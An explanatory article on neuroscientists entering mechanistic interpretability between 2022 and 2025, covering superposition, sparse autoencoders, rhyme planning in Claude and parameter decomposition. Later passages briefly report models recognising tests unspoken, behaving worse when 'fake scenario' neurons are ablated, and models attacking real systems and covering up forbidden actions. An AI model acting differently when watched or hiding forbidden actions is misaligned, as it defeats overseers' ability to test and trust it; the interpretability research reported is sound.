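# Neuroscientists in mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2025

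## Why artificial networks looked easier to study than brains

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition. Engineers choose the network's architecture, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, so the engineers end up with a working program without knowing how it works. Computational neuroscientists face a similar problem with brains. They use mathematical models and analysis of recordings to study how networks of brain cells process information. Between 2022 and 2025, some of them took jobs in interpretability at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the startup Goodfire and elsewhere. Part of the attraction is that an artificial network lets a researcher measure nearly everything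 that is out of reach in a brain.

A computational neuroscientist usually starts with recordings from some of an animal's brain cells, made, for example, while the animal looks at pictures. The researcher fits a mathematical model to some of the recordings and tests how well it predicts the rest. For part of the field, accurate prediction has become the main goal. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses. It argues that neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have been swapping habits, with neuroscientists taking up prediction while interpretability researchers look for mechanisms. Someone who had entered neuroscience to study mechanisms might well become interested in interpretability.

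Brain recordings cover a small sample of cells, and the same cell can fire differently in two identical experiments, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes. Much of neuroscience's methodology is therefore designed to extract information from a few noisy trials. Researchers studying artificial networks don't have this problem, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024).

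### A car detector, taken apart

InceptionV1 was among the best image-recognition networks of 2015. One of its neurons, number 447 in a layer named mixed4c, responds to cars. An artificial neuron is far simpler than a brain cell. It multiplies each input by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the results and, in this network, changes a negative total to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the car neuron's weights back to the previous layer and found that the neuron responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

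In an example with invented numbers, the car neuron has only two inputs. The wheel detector has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and the window detector has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1. The neuron also has a fixed offset of −1, so its activation is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 2 − 1 = 2.5. If the picture has no wheels or windows, the total is −1, which is set to 0.

"Car" is a feature here, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. The wheel detector, the window detector, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit, which is a set of features and connections that together carry out a computation. To test the circuit, a researcher can ablate the wheel detector, which means setting it to zero, and run the sum again. The sum comes to 1, so the wheels matter but the neuron still responds without them. Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion in a brain. In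 steering, the researcher instead holds the car feature at a high value, whatever the picture shows, and watches how the network's behaviour changes.

Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. There is room for the extra features because a space of *n* dimensions has exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, though only *n* that are exactly so. Researchers therefore usually describe a feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations, with a single neuron as the simplest case.

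Some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so researchers can't interpret it on its own.

### Zooming in

*Zoom In*'s lead author, Chris Olah, ran interpretability research at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. He and his colleagues wrote that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", in which researchers would treat single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study and be willing to spend thousands of hours tracing them.

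Olah and colleagues based the programme on three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, the last of which, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. They chose this precedent knowingly, because they saw value in stating a strong version of a belief that might fail.

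*Zoom In* gives stronger evidence for curve detectors than for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks. It presents seven lines of argument that certain neurons detect curves. The researchers generated images that made the neurons fire and collected natural images that did the same. When they rotated those images, the detector for the next orientation took over. They also tried artificial curves, read the detection algorithm from the weights, and looked at which later neurons used the result. Finally, they set all the weights by hand and got a detector that behaved much like the original. They noted that several of these tests are classic methods of visual neuroscience. For universality, they had what they called anecdotal evidence, chiefly that curve detectors and "high-low frequency" detectors (which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on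 the other) appear in four well-known image networks. Universality has since gained some support. In 2024, Olah said that follow-up work had found high-low frequency detectors in rodents, in the last part of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview with Anthropic staff.

Neuroscientists discussed these ideas with the *Zoom In* team early on. The team presented its work informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience, and thanked the vision scientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves (graphs of how a cell's response changes with the stimulus) and on families of related neurons. Olah had doubted that artificial networks resembled brains in more than superficial ways. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he wrote that he changed his mind because his group kept finding things that neuroscientists had found before. His main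 example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. It has a neuron that fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had already found a cell in the human brain that responded to the actress Halle Berry in the same three forms.

"I don't know anything much about actual neuroscience," Olah wrote in March 2021. When he set out the intuitions behind the field in June 2022, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he used a different comparison, likening the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program when only the machine-readable version survives. The network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, the activations to the memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

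The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand the network by trying them all. A programmer with an unknown program has the same problem and solves it by reading the code, which is finite. But an instruction like "y = x + 5" means nothing until the programmer knows what x and y represent. Olah concluded from this that splitting the activations into parts that people can understand separately is arguably the central task. None of this requires a neuroscientist in particular, and the practical case for the move rests more on a list he had drawn up the year before.

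### Six advantages, and what became of them in language models

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives six reasons why an artificial network is easier to study than a brain. The copy in circulation is unsigned, but Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, told an audience that he had written such an article and repeated most of its points. Nearly all the examples in the essay are image networks, but Anthropic's researchers were by then working on large language models, which predict text. Some of the advantages carry over to these models better than others.

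Artificial networks are easier to record from than brains. Neuroscientists record from a limited number of cells, cannot freely choose which, and may lose them. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to the same, unchanged neurons. This is as true of language models as of InceptionV1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls such work on language models "artificial neuroscience", with unlimited experiments and measurements as exact as the computer's arithmetic. Olah remarked that text adds another convenience, since researchers can edit a sentence and immediately see a neuron's activation change.

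Recording a single neuron is less informative in language models than in image networks, because language models have much more superposition. Olah attributes this difference to how rare many language features are. One photograph may contain dozens of vertical edges, whereas his own name, which language models do know, might come up once in a hundred million words. Features that rare hardly ever occur together, so a network can use the same neurons to represent many of them. Language also involves far more concepts worth storing. The problem may be familiar to neuroscientists. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) connects it with the old dispute over whether concepts are represented by single cells, known as "grandmother cells", or by whole populations.

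Neuroscientists have put enormous effort into mapping the connectome, the network of connections between cells, but even a complete map would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers with access to a language model's weights have all of this information from the start, but the weights are hard to interpret. Language models are transformers, which contain attention heads that use the text itself to determine how much each word should draw on earlier words, so the effective wiring changes from sentence to sentence. Superposition also adds apparent connections between features that are only side effects of packing the features together. Size is another difficulty. In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, at a time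 when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic about closing that gap, partly because recurring patterns can greatly simplify a network.

Weight-tying is the advantage that shrinks most as networks grow. In an image network such as InceptionV1, many neurons share the same weights, so one curve detector is repeated at every position in the picture, and a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah compared about 150 million neurons in human V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with about 1,000 in InceptionV1's early vision, generously defined. This somewhat overstates the difference, because it counts tied neurons only once. He also wrote that tying often cuts the number of distinct neurons by a factor of 10,000 or more, so counting every copy would bring the InceptionV1 figure to something like ten million. Still, a few people can work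 through 1,000 distinct neurons one by one, and Olah spent about five years, on and off, with the roughly 10,000 in the whole network. Transformers also tie weights, applying the same ones at every position in a text, but a large model still has far too many distinct neurons for anybody to inspect by hand.

Optimising the input met a more basic obstacle in language models, because text cannot be changed by small amounts. With an image network, a researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect a chosen neuron, adjusts the pixels to make it fire more, and repeats. If a whole dog's head emerges, the neuron responds to dogs' heads; if only an eye emerges, it probably responds to eyes. Olah valued this method because it separates cause from correlation. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, though he added a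 caveat about the constraints that researchers impose to keep the images legible. In text, a word can be swapped for another but not moved a little towards it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) wrote in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that for this reason nobody had yet applied the technique successfully to language models, although *ContextBench* (2025) describes earlier attempts on smaller models as partially successful.

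Thompson and colleagues adapted a method for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards, and searched for text that both activates a chosen feature and reads fluently. The trade-off appears in *ADAPT* (2026) as a quantity to minimise:

$$\text{loss}(t) = \lambda \, S(t) - f(t)$$

Here *f(t)* is the feature's activation on the prompt *t*, *S(t)* measures how improbable each next piece of text is according to the model, averaged over the prompt, and λ sets the weight given to fluency. Without the fluency term, the search usually produces gibberish that mixes scripts, punctuation and word fragments. With it, some words appear because they make the prompt fluent, not because they activate the feature, so the prompt loses the clear causal interpretation that Olah valued. The advantage therefore exists for language models, but it is weaker than for images.

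Researchers' ability to intervene in artificial networks has, if anything, grown. Neuroscientists can silence or activate cells with light, a technique called optogenetics, but the essay's examples from artificial networks were already more precise. Researchers had removed trees from generated images by ablating neurons, and had blinded a game-playing agent to one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. In language models, they can also replace the activity at one word with the activity from another, or delete whole layers, and then undo the changes. Steering works on commercial models too. Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic's researchers found a feature for security vulnerabilities in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that the model began to write insecure code when they forced the feature active. Interpreting an ablation is still harder than performing one. Olah, who cares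 a lot about animal welfare, also listed as a bonus that no animals suffer in these experiments.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that researchers with perfect data and perfect control can no longer blame gaps in their explanations on things they could not measure, and may still fail to find a satisfying mechanism. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, similarly told Wiblin that we know exactly what happens mathematically in current networks but do not know what it means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) judged that explanations still typically covered only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

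The last advantage on Olah's list is that colleagues can study the same network. Two neuroscientists never study the same neuron, whereas everyone working on InceptionV1 could look up neuron 4c:447, and OpenAI ran a public website, Microscope, with a page for every neuron. This advantage carries over to language models whose developers publish the weights, but largely not to others. Anthropic built a tool like Microscope for language models, called Lexiscope, and kept it internal.

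When a model's weights are private, outsiders lose more than a shared reference. If they can only send text to the model and read its reply, they cannot record its neurons, inspect its connections, calculate how to optimise an input for a feature, or ablate anything. They lose five of the six advantages and most of the sixth. They can study open models and hope that the findings carry over to closed ones, but whether they do depends on universality, the claim for which *Zoom In* had the weakest evidence.

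A neuroscientist who wanted full access to one of the private models therefore had a practical reason to join the company that owned it. By 2024 Olah had a few on his team at Anthropic, and thought others might like "an easier problem that's still very hard". In 2026 he put the case to a hall of them, in a keynote at the Cosyne conference that an attendee described in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*

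## Anthropic: two researchers and the work they did

Trenton Bricken, one of the neuroscientists on Olah's team, came to neuroscience almost by accident. Harvard admitted him to a doctoral programme in systems biology to work on protein design. In his first semester, a course project became a paper showing that attention, the operation in a transformer that draws on earlier words, closely approximates Sparse Distributed Memory under certain conditions. Pentti Kanerva developed this model of human memory in the 1980s, and it maps well onto the wiring of the cerebellum. Bricken had no lab for this kind of work and was thinking of leaving Harvard to find one when the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman took him in, as Bricken (2025) recalls in his thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*.

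Bricken's next papers were about sparsity, where only a small fraction of a network's neurons are active at any time. Anthropic was then trying to make the neurons of language models sparser so that people could interpret them. Bricken met Tristan Hume of Anthropic in a group conversation at a conference and later sent him drafts, which led to a residency and then a permanent job. He gave up a US National Science Foundation fellowship to take the residency. Around the same time, he was a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where he worked with Bruno Olshausen on sparse coding. In a 2024 podcast interview with Patel, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, he said that his own research and the interpretability team's had been running in parallel.

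This shared interest in sparsity, more than neuroscience in general, brought Bricken to Anthropic. He told Patel that he was "not the world's greatest neuroscientist", and that his main contribution had been to test existing ideas quickly and carefully. The team had five people when he joined, and it did not require a neuroscience degree. In the same interview, Sholto Douglas, a Google researcher, said that Olah had no formal background in machine learning when Google first hired him. Douglas also mentioned Andy Jones, who lacked a typical academic background too and drew Anthropic's interest with a paper on board games. Not every computational neuroscientist at Anthropic went into interpretability. Deep Ganguli, who has a doctorate in the subject from New York University, founded and leads the company's societal impacts team.

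### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s while working on vision. Many cells in V1 respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, and they wanted to know why a brain might describe images this way. They treated each small patch of a photograph as a sum of elements from a dictionary of small pictures. A program learned the dictionary from photographs of natural scenes, under the constraints that the sum resemble the patch and that few elements be active at once. Most of the elements it learned looked like short edges, much like the patterns V1 cells respond to, though Olshausen and Field had not built edges into the program.

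The dictionary can have more elements than the patch has pixels, which makes the method a natural candidate for untangling superposition. A researcher can replace the patch with the activations of a layer of neurons, and the small pictures with directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activations *x* and computes a strength *f* for each feature, using the same arithmetic as the car neuron described earlier. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d* and adds up the results, along with a fixed offset *b*:

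$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty adds up the features' strengths instead of counting how many are active, because training works by small adjustments and a count only changes in jumps.

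In an invented example, a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, the offset is zero and λ is 0.1. The dictionary has three features: "DNA" with the direction (1, 0), "Hebrew" with (0, 1) and "Arabic" with (0.6, 0.8). DNA at strength 3 and Hebrew at strength 4 rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Arabic at strength 5 also rebuilds them exactly, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4, but its penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The autoencoder so learns to represent the activations with Arabic alone. This is usually the better guess, because two rare features seldom occur together.

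As a side effect of the penalty, the autoencoder tends to make features look a little weaker than they are. If the strength of Arabic falls to 4.95, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty drops to 0.495, for a slightly lower total of 0.4975.

Olshausen and Field's method runs a new search for the best combination of elements for every image, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder estimates it in one step. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried this simpler approach on neural networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for preferring it. It can handle billions of examples, and a more powerful search might find features that the language model itself cannot extract. An encoder is built much like one of the model's own layers, so the model can probably extract whatever the encoder can.

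### *Towards Monosemanticity*

Anthropic's researchers had first hoped to train language models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each predicting a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that word right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers concluded that they would have to separate the features in ordinary models after training.

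The team chose a very small model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion pieces of text and trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, concentrating on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Of those features, 168 never fired in a large sample and another 292 hardly ever did, so the team left both groups out of its overall analysis.

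One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active and 98% of the text on which it is strongly active. Nobody would have found the feature by looking at neurons one at a time. When the researchers checked the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, they found Arabic in only one example for one neuron. They also ablated the feature, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Then they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum, and the model continued in Arabic. These two tests matter because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, so a feature that merely reflected a pattern in the training text would not be expected to change the output in the right way.

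The team picked the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to test, so it also needed to check how interpretable the typical feature was. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron with many meanings can seem to have only one if judged by its strongest activations alone. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The sample was small and had only one judge, but an automated test also favored the features. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to pick out the words that the feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared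 with 50% for random guessing.

The features also captured much of what the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With 131,072 features, the model kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these figures because there may be a long tail of rare features, in which case explaining each further percent would take more features.

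They had more trouble deciding whether the features were really the model's own. Two results suggested that they were. A second model trained from a different random start had a nearly identical Arabic feature, whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first. And when they scrambled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result, most of the resulting interpretable features were for single words. But the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken told Patel that a small dictionary might have one feature for birds, while a larger one would have separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows. One of the larger dictionaries in the paper has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. A researcher trying to list a model's basic parts therefore has no obvious place to stop, and the paper took no position on whether features are fundamental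 or just a convenient description.

### Sparse autoencoders since 2023

The paper became a chapter of Bricken's thesis, which he submitted in March 2025. By then Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found the security-vulnerability feature that Olah described. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders, and in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* three researchers called them "a valuable tool" and proposed a new variant. The two views are compatible, because sparse autoencoders can be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for and still be a poor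 choice for a task where the target is already clear.

A newer method from Anthropic also uses an autoencoder, but it describes activations in English instead of as a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 with this method before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team confirmed these findings by other means.

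Researchers have also brought sparse methods back to neuroscience. Demba Ba, who sat on Bricken's thesis committee, leads a Harvard group that worked with two neuroscience labs on a related technique called DUNL. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that his group worked on these methods before they became popular for language models. DUNL describes a cell's activity as a sum of short, typical responses to events, and estimates when each one happened and how strong it was. It works on a single cell in a single trial, whereas neuroscientists often have to average over many trials. In dopamine cells, for example, the researchers separated the response to how rewarding a stimulus is from the response to how noticeable it is. Ba adds that a person still has to label the components, and asks whether they are the true ones, much the same doubt Bricken and colleagues had about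 their features. In his thesis, Bricken wrote that Anthropic's version would probably work on brain data too, and that collaborations had begun.

Bricken has since moved on from mechanistic interpretability. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he now works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he is trying to get Claude to detect misaligned behaviour automatically.

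### Jack Lindsey and the planned rhyme

Jack Lindsey had a more conventional training in computational neuroscience. After studying mathematics and computer science at Stanford, he earned his doctorate at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where Ashok Litwin-Kumar advised him. He studied how changes in the connections between brain cells produce learning, and co-authored a 2020 study of the connectome of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly's brain. He joined Anthropic around 2024.

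His reasons for leaving resembled the advantages Olah listed. "Real neuroscience is just way too hard," he told his father, Brink Lindsey, in a podcast interview, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026). He mentioned the limits on recording and having to persuade the animal to do the task, whereas a language model will repeat any task as often as he likes.

When his father asked how studying animal brains qualified him to understand language models, Lindsey answered, "I'm not sure it does". He added that neuroscientists spend a lot of time thinking about how many simple units together produce behaviour, and that he now thinks the same way about how a model does arithmetic or recalls facts. The old experimental limits were gone, he said, but "a whole bunch of other stuff" turned out to be in the way, and researchers still don't really understand what happens inside language models.

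One of their clearest findings, which Lindsey and colleagues described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), is that Claude can plan a rhyme before it starts writing the line. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before Claude had written the first word of the second line, although a model that writes one word at a time could in principle leave the rhyme until the end. The plan also affected the words in between. According to Lindsey, the model wrote "like" because it could lead to a phrase ending in "rabbit".

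An active feature might not affect what the model writes, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" at the same point, it wrote a line that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. So the model was using the planned word and adjusting the rest of the line to fit it. Lindsey brings up this example when people say that language models only predict the next word. He thinks that is true in the same sense that a musician only plays the next note.

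To find such plans, the researchers had to trace how features affect one another. *Towards Monosemanticity* had mostly studied features one at a time. The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), whose 27 authors include Lindsey and Bricken. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire later tried the method on a mechanism they already understood.

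### From mechanisms to model psychology

Lindsey now leads a group at Anthropic called the model psych team. His MATS profile lists introspection, personas, emotion and awareness of being tested among the team's subjects. Awareness of being tested matters in practice because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In one earlier Claude model, the researchers found neurons that were active when a scenario looked fake. Lindsey said that when they turned these neurons off, the model "started doing more bad stuff". The result of this ordinary ablation bears directly on whether developers can trust their own tests.

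Work on emotion has been more controversial. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what it writes, and concluded that the model has "functional emotions". In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Gross (2026) compared this with what scientists know about emotion in animals and people. He argues that an emotion interprets a situation and reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation in response. He finds partial support for the interpretation in Claude but mixed evidence for the reorganisation, since the representations change the model's output without those wider effects.

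Gross also points out that Claude's representations of emotions are consistent and distinct, whereas the same human emotion produces variable patterns of brain activity. The researchers may have found the model's concept of an emotion such as fear, as people write about it, and a concept can be more consistent than the emotion itself. The concept would still matter for safety if it changes how the model acts, but it would be weaker evidence that the model has anything like the emotion.

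For years the interpretability team aimed at a complete understanding of neural networks, but by the end of 2026 it had changed its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of description. One reason was that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Another was that Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time, which Lindsey regards as a natural question for interpretability.

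## Goodfire, Google DeepMind and the wider recruitment

Lee Sharkey was working on interpretability by about 2019, earlier than Bricken or Lindsey, though he took a longer route to it. After studying medical sciences and neuroscience at Cambridge, he broke off his clinical training to work for the World Health Organization, where he wrote guidelines on treating cancer pain. According to his 2021 CV, he turned to AI and computational neuroscience in mid-2017. He took a master's in data analytics at Glasgow, then began another in neural systems and computation at the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich.

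Sharkey's first thesis plan in Zurich combined neuroscience and AI. He would train artificial agents on a visual task, work out what learning algorithm had formed inside them, and use the answer to interpret recordings from the prefrontal cortex of primates. He hoped that the same analysis would help people monitor AI systems for objectives learned in training. A group at DeepMind was doing almost the same study, so he put his own aside and wrote about rhythms in the visual cortex instead. Meanwhile, the Long Term Future Fund gave him $44,668 to review how researchers analyse brains and artificial agents, and to look for better ways of monitoring the agents. Unlike Lindsey, who moved to language models because brains were too hard to understand, Sharkey was already thinking about AI safety while he was studying neuroscience.

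### A test with known answers

Sharkey then joined Conjecture, an AI safety company, where he worked on sparse autoencoders with Beren Millidge and Dan Braun. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they had no direct way to check whether an autoencoder had found them. For *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they therefore made artificial activations. They chose random directions as the true features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and mixed a few at a time to make each activation. Then they trained an autoencoder on these activations without giving it the directions.

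The team was slightly surprised that the method recovered the true features of the artificial data. Its training rewarded only accurate reconstruction and few active features, and a different dictionary could have done well on both. The method also tolerated mistakes in the settings, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still recovered nearly all the true features. But when the team moved on to a small language model, the results looked different enough from the artificial case that they could not tell whether they had found the model's real features.

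They published early so that others could build on the work. A second group soon reproduced the artificial test and reported that Bricken, at Anthropic, and Adam Shai, another neuroscientist moving into the field, had also reproduced it. Bricken had also commented on the original draft. So Sharkey, Bricken and Shai were all interested in sparse coding before *Towards Monosemanticity* made it popular.

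### Splitting the weights

Sharkey later co-founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and by June 2025 he had left it for Goodfire, where his MATS profile lists him as a principal investigator. While at Apollo, he became less satisfied with sparse autoencoders. In August 2024, he posted two critical studies of them, one of which showed that a second autoencoder could break the first one's features into smaller pieces. In January 2025, he and his colleagues proposed an alternative.

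*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults of sparse autoencoders and related methods. These methods reconstruct activations with significant errors, do not identify one definite set of features, and do not explain why features are arranged as they are. They also describe what a network represents at each layer, but a researcher still has to work out how the weights turn one layer's features into the next layer's. In Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey said that splitting the weights focuses more on "the computations, rather than the results of the computations".

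Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. In an invented example, a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and stores two facts, one about the sky and one about grass:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row holds one neuron's weights. If the inputs for "sky" are 1 and 1, the full layer gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. The first component gives the same two numbers and the second gives zero, so a researcher can ablate the second without changing the output. If the inputs for "grass" are 1 and −1, the second component produces the entire output. The layer uses all four original weights for both facts, so a researcher inspecting the weights one at a time would not find this division.

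Braun and colleagues set three conditions for a good decomposition. The components must sum to the network's weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each component should be simple. Without the last condition, keeping the entire network as a single component would satisfy the other two. Roughly, the simplest possible component reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction, as both components in the example do. In a large network, a component can span many neurons and several layers.

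During training, the program estimates how much each component affected the network's output, then adjusts the most influential ones to reproduce that output without the rest. In three toy networks, it recovered mechanisms the researchers already knew, with small errors. Filan asked Sharkey whether the method finds parts that are really there or just the neatest description. Sharkey was undecided, and pointed out that even the designer of a toy network may prefer one description to another only because it is shorter.

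The first version took too much compute to use on larger networks and needed careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version that needs less compute. It tests whether components are unnecessary by switching them partly off in random combinations. Random sampling can miss the few combinations that do damage, so the next version searches for the most harmful ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to decompose a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

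They found components about as interpretable as those from activation-based methods, with less of the splitting that gives a large dictionary separate features for ravens and eagles. The conditions on the components help to explain the reduced splitting. If a raven component and an eagle component each contained all the machinery for birds, the sum of the components would include it twice, and a third component would have to subtract the extra copy. Switching off only some of the three would then change the output. The team also traced computations shared by several attention heads and rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

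This is progress on the problem Sharkey set out to solve, but on a very small model. Sparse autoencoders work on a model with 671 billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho. Parameter decomposition also requires knowing the strength of every connection, so neuroscientists could not apply it to a brain even with a complete connectome.

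### Ching Fang and the maze

Ching Fang came to Goodfire more directly from academic neuroscience. She defended her doctorate in September 2024 at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, where Lindsey had also trained. Her doctoral research was on episodic memory (the memory of particular events) and the hippocampus, a brain region that supports it. That October she became a postdoctoral researcher with Kanaka Rajan at Harvard. In June 2025 she began a fellowship at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. She moved to a fellowship at Goodfire in September, and the company hired her full time in November.

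That June, *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) examined how a transformer learns to navigate a new maze. Mice can learn a maze after a few successful trials, whereas standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which adjust their estimates a little after each reward, are much slower. One explanation is that animals recall specific past events and use them in the new situation. Theories of episodic memory often separate the address of a memory from its content. Transformer attention has a similar division between a key, which determines when the model retrieves an earlier item, and a value, which holds what it retrieves.

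Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer on many mazes. For each maze, the model received a log of an imaginary animal's exploration, followed by the animal's current location, and had to choose the best next move. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it had to learn about each new maze from the log alone, a process called in-context learning. Earlier researchers had put the current location first. Fang and Rajan put it last so that the model could use the log as a store of memories when choosing a move. They also took their two types of maze from rodent research. One was a five-by-five grid loosely based on the Morris water maze, a standard memory test, and the other was a branching maze with 127 locations, like one that mice learn quickly.

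In the grid, the model performed almost perfectly after finding the reward once. It took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. It also did better than standard algorithms trained on the same log, though this comparison favours the transformer, which had already trained on many similar mazes.

More surprisingly, the way the model chose its moves did not clearly fit either of the usual categories of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn how valuable each location is, while model-based methods plan a route. In the branching maze, Fang and Rajan could read a location's value from the activations only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the model through the maze. When they blocked attention to memories of the places between the model and its goal, it still chose correctly, so it was not retracing the route as it chose.

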